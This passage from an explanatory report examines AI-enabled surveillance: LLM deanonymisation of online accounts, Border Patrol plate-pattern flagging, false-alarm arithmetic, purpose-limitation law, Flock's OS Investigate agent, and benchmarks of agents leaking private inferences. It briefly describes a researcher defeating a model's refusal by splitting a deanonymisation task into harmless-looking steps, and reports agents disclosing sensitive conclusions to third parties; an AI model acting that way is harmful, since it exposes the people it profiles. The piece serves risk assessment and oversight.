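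The full system found 45.1% of the accounts when its threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were right. Vector search alone found 4.4%, and an older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and probably leave more clues than people who are. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it inflates the share of people found more than it affects the reliability of the answers. They also tested their agent on a case with real anonymity, interviews with scientists from which the AI company Anthropic had removed some details. Of 33 scientists who discussed past research, the agent appears to have identified nine, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

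Cities hold a lot of unstructured text, such as complaints, service requests and replies to consultations. An anonymous comment from "a nurse on nights who cycles in from the north side" might once have been safe because finding its author would have taken too long. At $4 an attempt, trying to find out who wrote each of a hundred such comments would cost at most $400.

### Flagging patterns without a suspect

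Search, inference and linking can all start with a question about a particular person or vehicle, but continuous flagging covers everybody from the start. Software compares each new record with a pattern and alerts someone when the record looks unusual. The data can come from sources other than cameras, such as smart-meter readings, which police have gone through to look for cannabis growers.

The largest documented example involving vehicles is a US Border Patrol programme. Tau and Burke (2025) reported it for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, drawing on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records. The Border Patrol combines records from its own plate readers with data from the DEA's national network and, since 2020, from private companies' readers. An algorithm uses a vehicle's origin,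 destination and route to flag departures from what the agency calls normal "patterns of life". Drivers have attracted suspicion for using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. The AP could not establish how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

A person then reviews the flag and may pass a tip to local police, who find a traffic offence to justify a stop. Officers call these "whisper stops" because the driver never learns the real reason. In 2022 sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had driven to a town near the border, stayed overnight in a hotel and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. They held him for over an hour, searched his car and found nothing, which a deputy said happens "nine times out of 10".

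In February 2025 police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a driver for a small parcel company at the Border Patrol's request. They found no contraband but arrested him over several thousand dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges. By his own estimate, the employer spent $20,000 on lawyers to clear the driver and recover the trailer.

The programme has also grown well beyond its authorisation. Under a 2017 policy document, the agency could hide readers for a set period during an investigation and would then remove them. In October 2025 an AP photographer visited more than two dozen sites in Arizona where the agency had obtained permits and found most of the hidden equipment still there. Customs and Border Protection says a strict policy framework and the constitution govern its use of the readers. Lawmakers questioned the programme's legality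 within days, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). In a letter his office published, Senator Markey objected to pretextual stops prompted by an algorithm's predictions.

Nobody outside the agency knows how often the flags are right. One former agent claimed the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another sector knew of no seizure from plate patterns alone. Results may well have varied by place, and the 85% may count only cases an experienced agent had already picked out from the flags.

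### The arithmetic of false alarms

A system that classifies most vehicles correctly can still be wrong nearly every time it flags one. Suppose that 30 of the 300,000 vehicles in the invented city carry drugs, and that the video company offers software that detects 90% of such vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will correctly flag 27 vehicles and wrongly flag about 3,000, so about 0.9% of its flags will be right.

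The result depends mostly on how rare the wanted vehicles are. The next table keeps detection at 90% and lowers the false-alarm rate.

| Innocent vehicles wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 27 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 27 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 30 | 27 | 47% |

To reach the former agent's 85%, the software could wrongly flag only about five of nearly 300,000 innocent vehicles. Smugglers may be much more common than one in 10,000 on a remote border road, which would make 85% easier to reach, but that figure is hard to believe for an ordinary city.

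At ten minutes a flag, checking all 3,027 would take about 500 hours, or 63 people working an eight-hour day, and the system may produce a similar number the next day. Supporters of such systems can argue that a flag is only a lead for a person to check, but a department without 63 spare people will check less carefully or act on flags it hasn't checked. The mistakes will fall more heavily on people who work nights, deliver goods or care for a relative across town, because they drive in ways that look unusual and will do so again the next day.

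A better reply is that the operator can set a stricter threshold. Lermen and colleagues studied the effect of stricter thresholds on matching online accounts, including a case where only one account in 10,000 had a match, the same rarity as the wanted vehicles in the invented city. Their system could still be right in 90% of its answers if it answered only when very confident, but it then found only about 9% of the people who had a match. At that rate, the operator would find about three of the 30 wanted vehicles. Even that is probably optimistic, because a forum user's hundreds of comments contain far more evidence about who they are than a car's route does about what is in its boot.

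### Questions to ask before deployment

An operator can find out most of this before connecting anything, by testing the system on volunteers whose details it already knows. In the invented city, 20 staff members could agree to drive and walk past the cameras on set dates and write down some facts about themselves. The transport department would then ask the system these questions, giving it access to every database the agent will have in service.

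- Can a colleague who has only a written description find a volunteer's car, or the volunteer on foot? The test should use words that appear in no label or menu.
- What will the model state about a volunteer's job, income, health or religion? Testers should try several prompts, including ones that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and score the answers against the facts. The model's own account of its reasoning is poor evidence.
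- Can the system still name a volunteer after staff remove names and plates?
- Does anything run when nobody is searching? For each automatic alert, the vendor should supply the false-alarm rate, and the department should estimate how many real cases exist and work out the share of correct flags.
- What does the software store that was not there before, such as vectors or written descriptions of people, and how long does it keep them?

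If a model refuses a request during these tests, it may still be capable of carrying it out. An earlier researcher, Li, got around a model's refusal to identify interviewed scientists by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps, and recovered six of 24 identities. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block such work, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which are common uses of models. Testers should therefore try each step separately as well as the whole request.

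The answers can also go out of date when the model changes, even if the cameras don't. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models on 36 privacy-related attributes and found that the risk comes more from a model's ability to reason than from its ability to recognise what is in an image. A model upgrade meant to improve reasoning may therefore reveal more about people in footage that the city has held for weeks. Changing a setting on the same model can also increase what it finds. When Lermen and colleagues had a model reason for longer before confirming a match, the share of accounts it found at 99% precision rose from 36.0% to 45.1%.

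Limits that researchers report one year may not hold the next. The Karlsruhe network failed when the antenna moved. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) tested a different system, which recognises people's activity and posture from the same kind of reports, in rooms it had not been trained on. Its accuracy was 86.6% to 87.8%, against 89.5% to 91.3% when its training included the room. Recognising a posture is easier than recognising a person, so the new result does not overturn the old one. However, an assessor who had written "works only in the room where it was trained" would need to revise that, at least for posture.

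The invented city's department should keep the volunteers' footage, with their consent, and the list of questions, and run the same test after every model update. Since the footage stays the same, any new correct answer must come from the software. The department should record each run in the inventory with the date and model version. This works only if the video company announces its updates, and its contract, which the department signed for traffic signals, may not require it to.

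## Testing whether a new use fits the original purpose

The volunteer tests show the invented city's transport department what the search agent can find. The department told drivers that the cameras were for "signal timing", so it then has to decide which of those findings it may use. A reviewer can first compare the old and new purposes in law, then consider what the people recorded had reason to expect. Finally, the reviewer can examine the analysis itself, which may need its own justification even where the purposes match.

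### The GDPR's compatibility test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most handling of personal data by companies and public bodies, though a separate directive covers police work. Article 5(1)(b) requires an organisation to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. A new purpose can differ from the original and still be compatible. In 2013, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, advised that each case needs its own assessment and warned against purposes so vague that almost any use would fit, such as "future research".

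There are three routes to a new purpose, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) sets out. The people concerned can consent to it, an EU or national law can authorise it, or the controller can show that it is compatible with the old one. For the third route, Article 6(4) lists five factors, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* summarises:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
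- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they concern health, religion or other sensitive matters, or criminal convictions;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The regulation doesn't weight the factors or set a threshold for compatibility. *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that the EU's Court of Justice has tightened the first factor by requiring "a concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" between the purposes. The new use must also respect people's legitimate expectations.

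Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company, copied customer records into a test database after a server fault. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2022 that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose, because the company needed accurate records to serve those customers. But Digi kept the copy long after it fixed the fault, which the rules on storage don't allow.

The second case, decided in 2023, arose from a dispute over a builder's bill in Sweden. Builders there must keep an electronic register of who is on site so that tax officials can detect undeclared work. The customer wanted to use the register as evidence of how many hours the staff had actually worked. The court treated this as a new purpose, which needed a basis in national law, and told the Swedish judges to weigh the workers' interests before ordering disclosure.

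Guidelines from the EU-funded project PANELFIT treat consent as specific to the purposes people agreed to, so a controller that relied on consent for the original use cannot justify a new one by applying the five factors alone.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of the test. Part 5 replaces Article 6(4) of the UK GDPR with an Article 8A that has similar factors, but the Act also lists purposes that automatically count as compatible, including detecting crime. A British council could therefore send footage to detectives without weighing the factors, if the disclosure was necessary and had a legal basis.

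### "Routine use" under the US Privacy Act

American law developed the same principles in the 1970s but applied them seriously only to the government and to credit reporting (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019, *The European Union general data protection regulation*). The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records about citizens and permanent residents that federal agencies retrieve by name or another identifier. An agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies.

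The most relevant exception is for a "routine use". The agency must have published the use in the Federal Register, with 30 days for comment, but notice alone is not enough. The use must also be compatible with the purpose of collection. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), navy investigators had passed a file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. A federal appeals court held that there must be "some meaningful degree of convergence" between an agency's purpose in gathering information and its purpose in disclosing it. The court found that the navy had not shown this.

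In practice, the agency that wants the new use is the first to decide whether it fits the original purpose. The DEA, for example, considers traffic stops compatible with the purpose of a license plate database that it built to catch drug traffickers.

The test also applies only when a record leaves the agency. Staff may use any record they need for their duties, so an agency that ran a new AI model over its own files might never have to ask whether the use was routine. The Act does not apply to city or state police, who own most of the cameras discussed here.

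### Contextual integrity

In the 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a way to directly test a flow of information. She argues that people mostly want their information to move in ways that suit the setting in which they gave it, rather than to be kept secret. Five things describe any such flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms of transmission, such as confidentiality or a legal duty.

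When a patient tells a doctor about an illness, the doctor keeps it confidential. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the subject and the information are the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and most people would call it a betrayal. In San Diego, the council had approved sending anonymous traffic codes to planners and the public. The police received video of identifiable people, on request, for investigations, so the recipient, the type of information and the terms had all changed.

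Nissenbaum argues that a new flow of information can be justified even if it departs from custom. The departure counts against the proposal at first, and the reviewer then asks whose interests the new flow affects and whether it serves the aims of the setting better than the old one did. For example, doctors who report infectious diseases to health authorities break confidence, but they do so to protect health, which is the purpose of medicine.

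The method can detect a change that nobody has described as a new purpose. When Flock let police search plate-reader images by description, the senders, recipients and official purpose stayed the same, but the type of information changed from plates to the appearance of cars and people.

Its weakness is that it relies on existing norms, which change with practice. If officers search cameras for ten years, people come to expect it, and the next extension will look like a small step. Swedish legislators reasoned similarly when they cited an old, narrow surveillance act in support of a wider one. A reviewer can guard against this by comparing the proposal with the dated promise in the inventory rather than with what people now expect.

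### The German judgment on police data analysis

Police who analyse records they already hold can follow every rule about purposes and still learn far more about people than anyone expected. The German Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023) deals with this problem at length.

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, Palantir's analysis platform, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. Hesse's parliament passed a law the next year to cover what the police were already doing. Hamburg adopted a nearly identical law in 2019 but never used it. HessenDATA connected three police databases, one of which held the records of all police cases, including traffic accidents. It therefore covered witnesses, people who had reported crimes and drivers who had been in a collision. When the judges asked about this, Hesse's interior ministry replied that nobody in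 the files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because any record of a person made them involved. The police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it.

The court began with the ordinary rules on purpose limitation. Police may keep using data for the original purpose if the same authority uses them for the same task and to protect the same legal interests. Within those limits, an officer can follow up old data as a lead without fresh suspicion. Any other use is a change of purpose and needs a law of its own. Use by an authority that received the data from another always counts as a change. Officials can apply these rules only if they know where each record came from, so the court expects data to carry labels. Both states had laws requiring labels, but nobody was applying them.

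The court tests a change of purpose with a standard called hypothetical recollection. The reviewer imagines that the data don't exist yet and asks whether police could constitutionally collect them for the new purpose by equally intrusive means. Suppose police tapped a phone to stop a kidnapping and heard the speaker mention a stolen bicycle. They may not use the recording to find the bicycle, because they could not have tapped the phone for that purpose. If they heard plans for a different kidnapping, they could act on them with less evidence than the original tap required, as long as they had a specific reason to investigate further. The court is stricter about recordings from inside homes and data from hacked devices, where every new use requires a danger serious enough to justify the original intrusion.

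The court's most important holding for AI was that automated analysis interferes with people's rights in itself, separately from the collection of the data, and that purpose limitation may not be enough to justify it. The court reasoned that purpose limitation dates from when people read and linked the records, and the time this took limited how much they could discover. Automated analysis is meant to remove that limit. Software can combine individually lawful records into a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have assembled by hand.

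How much justification the analysis needs depends on the data and methods it can use. It is more intrusive if it covers uninvolved people, searches for statistical anomalies without starting from a known fact, or scores how dangerous a person is. It is less intrusive if it only looks up a name, or if it identifies dangerous places without producing information about individuals.

| What the law lets the analysis do | What the police need |
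|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles, or expose uninvolved people to investigation | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty, the security of the state or something of similar weight |
| Something less serious, because the law limits the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to a considerable interest, or a lower level of danger to a very weighty one |
| Find only what officers could realistically have found more slowly by hand, or only identify dangerous places | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

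An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts that point to a type of incident, a foreseeable time and particular people. Knowing from general experience that such crimes happen is not enough.

Both states argued that their police did not use all the powers the law gave them, and that the technology could not yet do everything the law allowed. The court rejected this argument and judged the laws by what they permitted. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to try to exclude the most advanced techniques, but the judges found that this made no real difference. A reviewer can apply the same principle to a contract or policy by treating anything the vendor's terms allow the software to do in its next version as part of the proposal, even if nobody plans to use those functions.

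### What Hesse, Hamburg and Bavaria did next

The court struck down the part of each law that let police analyse data to prevent future crimes without an identifiable danger. This power accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases a year. The part that let police analyse data to avert existing dangers stayed in force because the complaints against it were inadmissible. For the same reason, the court did not decide whether the two states had followed the ordinary purpose rules.

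Hamburg's provision became void at once, with little practical effect because the police had never used it. Hesse could keep its provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under conditions listed in the court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the state. They had to explain this in writing each time and exclude information from phone taps, phone traffic records, long-term observation, undercover officers and similar sources.

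A state that wants its police to search databases before there is an identifiable danger must limit that power in the statute itself. The legislature must specify which databases the platform may include and how far the software may link them, and it must expressly rule out self-learning systems. The police can fill in technical details if they publish them.

Hesse amended its law in 2023. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil liberties organisation behind the first complaints, argues that the new version still leaves essential rules to the police, and it filed another complaint in June 2024. Bavaria's law was passed after the judgment and covers VeRA, a platform that also runs on Gotham. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the Bavarian police used VeRA for at least a year before any law covered it. GFF filed a complaint against that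 law in July 2025. This complaint and the 2024 complaint against Hesse's law were both pending in mid-2026. In February 2026, the court declined to hear a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia, which had rewritten its law a few months earlier.

GFF is a party to these cases, and the court has yet to decide whether the new laws fall short, as GFF argues. The order of events seems clear. Hesse bought its platform before it had a specific law for it and, if GFF is right, so did Bavaria. In each state, the debate about whether to have the system took place after the police had begun to rely on it.

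### Training a model as a new use

The GDPR's protections still apply when a company passes personal data to others. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe how a company must vet its service providers and bind them by contract, so that a supplier three steps away is under the same limits. An AI model trained on the data can fall outside these protections, because the regulation applies only to personal data and the model may contain none that anyone can identify.

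Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of a clinical model reused to score insurance risks. The researchers could remove the patients' names before training, and the insurer would apply the model to customers who were never patients. The patients' records would then help set other people's premiums, even though the patients' own privacy was protected. The GDPR covers the original records and the insurer's data about its own customers, but it may not cover the model that connects the two.

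Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose applying the purpose limit to the model itself. Whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose, and nobody could use it for anything else, whether or not it contained personal data. An auditor could then check each use against that purpose, much as they could check a camera's use against the original purpose in its inventory entry.

The proposal works much better for a model that predicts one disease than for a model that can do almost anything. The search model in the invented city's agent can find a van, a coat or a political sticker, and a stated purpose such as "searching images" would allow all three searches. A purpose limit would probably have to apply to each deployment of such a model, where the operator knows what the search is for. Enforcement is the harder problem, since copies of a model's weights can reach people who never saw the statement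 of purpose.

The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because people may be able to extract some of that data from it. If they can, the GDPR already applies to the model too. Training is also a use of the data, so a controller has to test it against the original purpose like any other use.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

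In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to make AI training easier in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, a new article would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data without consent. Companies would still have to show that the processing was necessary, balance their interests against people's rights, and let anyone object without giving a reason.

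In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states had come out explicitly against the article. But the position they agreed on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), includes it as Article 88bis. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, though lawyers dispute it, and that the article would write the practice into law.

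None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The two institutions then have to negotiate a common text.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much the article would change. The privacy organisation noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make almost any use lawful "in the context of AI", including the use of decades-old data about people who were never customers, and that the safeguards it mentions already exist. beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the Commission's draft. It argues that companies can already invoke a legitimate interest and that the draft doesn't address the real conflict, which is that the GDPR requires purposes to be fixed in advance while nobody can predict what an AI system will find.

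The two readings differ partly because they concern different questions. A legal ground determines whether an organisation may process data at all, while purpose limitation determines whether it may reuse data collected for another purpose. Article 88bis concerns the legal ground, so on an ordinary reading a company would still have to pass the compatibility test before training on data it had collected for something else. noyb fears that courts and regulators will treat a declared legitimate interest as settling both questions, and the wording is ambiguous enough to make that fear reasonable.

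The article would change little for a city, because the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interest when carrying out their tasks. It could matter a great deal to the city's suppliers.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data would often fall outside the GDPR. A video company holding the invented city's sightings under random codes might then have argued that the rules no longer applied to it. The Council kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

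The second concerns research, which the GDPR already presumes to be compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), from April, describes a change that would also remove the need to run the Article 6(4) test. An earlier draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), kept the safeguards. The change's effect will depend largely on who counts as a researcher, and the Commission's proposal did not exclude work with a commercial aim.

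### The case for reuse, and the replies

Strict purpose limits have drawbacks. Hesse's government defended its platform by pointing to the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while information about it sat in separate police systems. The constitutional court accepted the argument up to a point, finding that the aim was legitimate and that no less intrusive method would work as well.

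In 2020 Elizabeth Williamson and colleagues linked the pseudonymised records of 17 million adults in England to almost 11,000 deaths involving covid-19, and showed which conditions and backgrounds carried the highest risk. Doctors had collected those records to treat patients. The researchers could hardly have done this during the pandemic if they had needed each patient's consent.

But the study was possible without abandoning purpose limits. A government notice authorised the use of the records, and the researchers analysed them where they were already held and published their code. In GDPR terms, the study relied on law and safeguards. The rule mostly requires someone to justify reuse openly and restrict the result, though people who want looser limits sometimes describe it as a ban on reuse.

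Supporters of cameras usually point to solved crimes, and San Diego's police credited their cameras with helping to solve more than 100. Such counts don't show how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. In 2024, Flock claimed that its technology helped to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. The company's employees wrote the study behind the claim, and one of the academics who oversaw it later told 404 Media that he had concerns about the data.

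Controlled studies of plate readers are older and less favourable. Cynthia Lum, Christopher Koper and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2011 in which police in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions patrolled half of 30 crime hot spots with plate readers. The readers did not reduce crime there. In Mesa, Arizona, Bruce Taylor, Koper and Daniel Woods found that officers with readers checked far more plates and found more stolen cars than officers without them, but car theft did not fall as a result.

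These trials used a few readers mounted on patrol cars, before cities had networks of fixed cameras with searchable histories. They provide some evidence about deterrence but little about investigation, which is now the main selling point. Koper and Lum's later study of a large deployment in Charlotte, North Carolina, found some signs that police were solving more car thefts and robberies. On this evidence, plate readers probably help solve certain crimes, particularly those involving cars, but nobody has shown convincingly that they prevent many.

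Even a large total benefit would not justify every use. The German standard of hypothetical recollection helps because it is applied to each kind of case separately. A city would probably have let police install a camera to catch a murderer, so using existing footage for that meets the standard. It would be much less likely to let them install one to catch someone who dumped a mattress, yet San Diego's police used streetlight video in an illegal dumping case. Anyone who cites solved crimes to support a new use should therefore say which crimes, and accept that the use be limited to them.

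### The invented city's proposal

If the invented city were in an EU country, the Privacy Act would not apply to it, though the practice of publishing each new use for comment would be worth copying. The German judgment concerns police powers, but the transport department can use it as a benchmark for how intrusive an analysis is.

The video company demonstrated a search for every white van that stopped near the hospital last week. If the agent added the owners' names from the permit register, this use would fail on all five factors, with only a weak argument on the first. Stopped vans hold up traffic, which gives the search some link with signal timing, but the owners' names don't help to time signals. Drivers cannot avoid the cameras, and permit holders gave their addresses to get a parking space. Stops near a hospital can reveal illness. A wrong match could bring an innocent driver a fine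 or a visit from the police. Pseudonymisation would not help, because the search is meant to produce names.

Contextual integrity gives the same answer in fewer steps. Traffic engineers used to receive data on traffic flow, and would now receive data on where named people had been.

The court's question of what staff could have found by hand is harder to answer. If four cameras cover the hospital, a week of their video lasts 672 hours, or 84 working days. Detectives might watch it all to solve a murder, but nobody would do so over blocked lanes. So whether the search reveals more than the city could "realistically" have learned without automation depends on how serious the reason for the search is, and the agent does not have that information.

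The department also has four other requests.

| Proposed use | Comparison with "signal timing" | How intrusive the analysis is | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report which lanes vans block, by hour | Close link | Concerns places, not people | Approve, if the output contains no plates or images |
| Give detectives an hour of video from the two cameras nearest a stabbing | No link, so it needs a law that authorises it | Shows what an officer could see by watching | Approve each written request under that law |
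| Send police a nightly list of cars with unusual routes | No link | Very high: it covers everyone and starts from no known fact | Refuse |
| Let the video company train its search model on the footage | No link; the benefit goes to other customers | Depends on what the model retains | Refuse; offer footage of consenting volunteers |

If the department approved the nightly list by calling it "traffic analysis", that justification would fail because the list would still contain drivers. Hamburg's change of wording failed for the same reason.

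A refusal covers only the use that somebody described. The agent can already read plates for the lane reports, and the parking office may have its own reasons to let the agent look up permits. If the department approves each of those uses separately, a staff member could still get the names of the van owners by asking for them in two steps.

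## Checking what an AI agent can combine from its tools

People can approve each of an agent's connections for a sensible reason without anyone approving what the agent can do with all of them together, as in the example of the invented city's van owners.

In database engineering, a join matches records from two sources, for example by number plate. Organisations could always join their databases, but they needed an analyst who understood both, a project with a budget and often a data-sharing agreement. Each step took time and gave somebody a chance to object. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) revisits two famous cases in which outsiders identified people in anonymous records, one involving Netflix ratings and the other AOL search logs. Such work used to take expertise, custom methods and a lot of manual labour. Police had a similar but easier task. According to 404 Media's report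 on Nova, an officer with a plate might get the owner's name from the vehicle registry and then search public records to learn more.

An agent can do all of this in response to one typed sentence, probably within minutes, without anyone buying anything, signing anything or changing a setting. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) lists low-cost matching of fragments from different platforms to one person as a root cause of the privacy risk from agents. The combined data may exist only while the agent writes its answer, in which case an inventory of databases won't include them.

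### OS Investigate

In August 2026 WIRED reported on an agent that Flock was testing with police, called OS Investigate and previously Nightshift. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* says the reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron reconstructed it from files exposed through Flock's login pages. *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate* (Kresak, 2026) reports that the code listed 45 functions the agent can call. These functions let it draw on plate scans, camera metadata, case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases.

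Officers can write their own requests or use any of 69 prepared prompts, which they can edit, according to Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Of the prompts WIRED examined, 19 look for patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the agent returns the people or vehicles that fit. One prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another has the agent start with people arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them.

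A third prompt asks the agent to find likely witnesses by identifying the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. The agent would probably fetch every plate scan in the area, count the scans for each plate and rank the results. It could then look up the owners in an identity database, which can supply addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* points out that the prompt doesn't require an incident. If nothing has happened, the "witnesses" are the people who live in the neighbourhood or often visit it. The system filters out buses, lorries, trailers and business vans, which leaves mostly private cars.

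Some of these searches existed before the agent. In 2025 the ACLU of South Dakota noted that Flock already advertised a "Convoy Search" for vehicles often seen together and a search for vehicles seen in several places. OS Investigate can combine such patterns with arrests, emergency calls and names. It also ranks a driver's "associates" by how often their cars appear at the same camera, so the list could include a neighbour who leaves for work at the same time every morning.

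The reporters never used the tool, and they couldn't see the model's instructions or the checks on Flock's servers in the code. Either could block some of these requests. The form asks officers for a reason but doesn't appear to require a certain length or level of detail, though a server could reject an empty one. WIRED's findings are therefore good evidence of what Flock designed the tool to do, but weaker evidence of what police have done with it.

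Flock didn't dispute the features. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said that OS Investigate was separate from the plate-reader product and still in development with a small group of police partners. He said its capabilities might change before a wider release. The company also described OS Investigate as a way to work across information that agencies can already access.

That last argument is reasonable when an officer starts with a suspect. The officer could already have looked up the suspect's plate, case history and address separately, and the agent saves time. The argument is much weaker for the 14 prompts that don't start with a suspect, because no officer could realistically have compared every car in a neighbourhood with police files by hand. Germany's constitutional court similarly distinguished looking up a name from searching for anomalies. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told Kresak's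 news agency that the tool moves from investigating suspicious people to "deciding who is suspicious". Buchodi, the pseudonymous security researcher who worked with WIRED, thought the tool might be quite useful to investigators but could flag a lot of innocent activity.

On 13 August Flock announced that officers would have to attach case codes to their searches by the end of 2026. If the rule covers OS Investigate, a case code would at least tie each search to an incident. But The Next Web observes that Flock designed the rule for searches that a person starts, whereas in OS Investigate one request can set off many searches.

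### Counting the combinations

OS Investigate has 45 tools, so a reviewer checking every pair would have 45 × 44 ÷ 2 = 990 pairs to consider. There are 45 × 44 × 43 ÷ 6 = 14,190 sets of three. At ten minutes each, the pairs would take one person about four weeks and the sets of three more than a year. If Flock added a 46th tool, there would be 45 new pairs and 990 new sets of three to check.

These figures are an upper bound on the useful combinations of different tools, since most combinations, such as a function that draws a map and one that formats a report, reveal little. An agent can also call the same tool twice, perhaps to find cars seen at two different places, so a reviewer should check what each tool can reveal when used repeatedly.

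Database engineers would shorten the list by looking for shared fields. A license plate links a camera scan to a registered owner, and an address links an arrest to an emergency call. This is a good start, but it misses records that a language model can connect by their meaning. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant preparing a weekly expense report. The bank statement contains a restaurant charge, the calendar has a lunch at the same time, the contacts list shows that the other guest recruits for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete clauses. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and says so in a report to the employee's manager.

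### Experiments on ordinary requests

Qiao and colleagues tested how often agents do this when nobody is attacking them and the user has asked for something harmless. They built 1,000 synthetic cases, each starting from a sensitive conclusion, such as a health condition. They split the evidence for it into two to five fragments and placed each in the output of a different tool, next to information that the task needed. They then checked that no single output supported the conclusion but all of them together did.

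Each model saw the request and descriptions of six tools, chose which to use, received their stored outputs and wrote an answer. It could complete every task without mentioning the sensitive conclusion. The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, but 88.6% of their answers stated or clearly implied the conclusion. The leakage rate rose from 78.7% when the evidence came from two tools to 93.4% when it came from five.

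Every case contained a secret for the agent to find, so 88.6% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The rise with the number of tools is more useful for deciding what to connect, although the added tools also held more fragments of evidence.

Telling the agent to include only what the task required lowered leakage only slightly in four of the models, from 89.4% to 87.1%. The same instruction worked better when the models could reason at length first, but 69.8% of answers still leaked. In 11% of cases with reasoning switched on, the conclusion appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer. An organisation that stores agents' reasoning for audits would therefore store these conclusions. Training one model to avoid such leaks reduced its rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases.

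Two other tests, both based on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, checked whether assistants pass on information that is inappropriate for the recipient. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents access to a simulated set of personal apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shopping list. A typical task was to send a colleague the office supplies from a list that also contained private purchases. Twelve of the agents leaked information in more than half of the 117 scenarios.

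The researchers had searched for scenarios that made other agents leak, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Both usually included the information the task required, so a buyer can't tell from how well an agent does its work how likely it is to leak.

Three simple interventions reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points in Goel and Gurevych's test, a far larger reduction than Qiao and colleagues got from instructions when the models weren't reasoning. One likely explanation is that an agent can more easily leave a private item off a list than avoid drawing a conclusion from evidence it has to read for the task.

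Checking only an agent's final answer may also miss data it leaked to its tools. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through 2,150 business tasks in fields such as healthcare, insurance and recruiting, and recorded what each tool received. A patient's symptoms, for example, belong in a clinical record but not in a payment system. Agents took 51% of the opportunities to disclose something forbidden in support tickets, and 35% in messages handing work to another team. Leaks often went through free-text boxes, probably because an agent can put anything in them.

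### Data split between several agents

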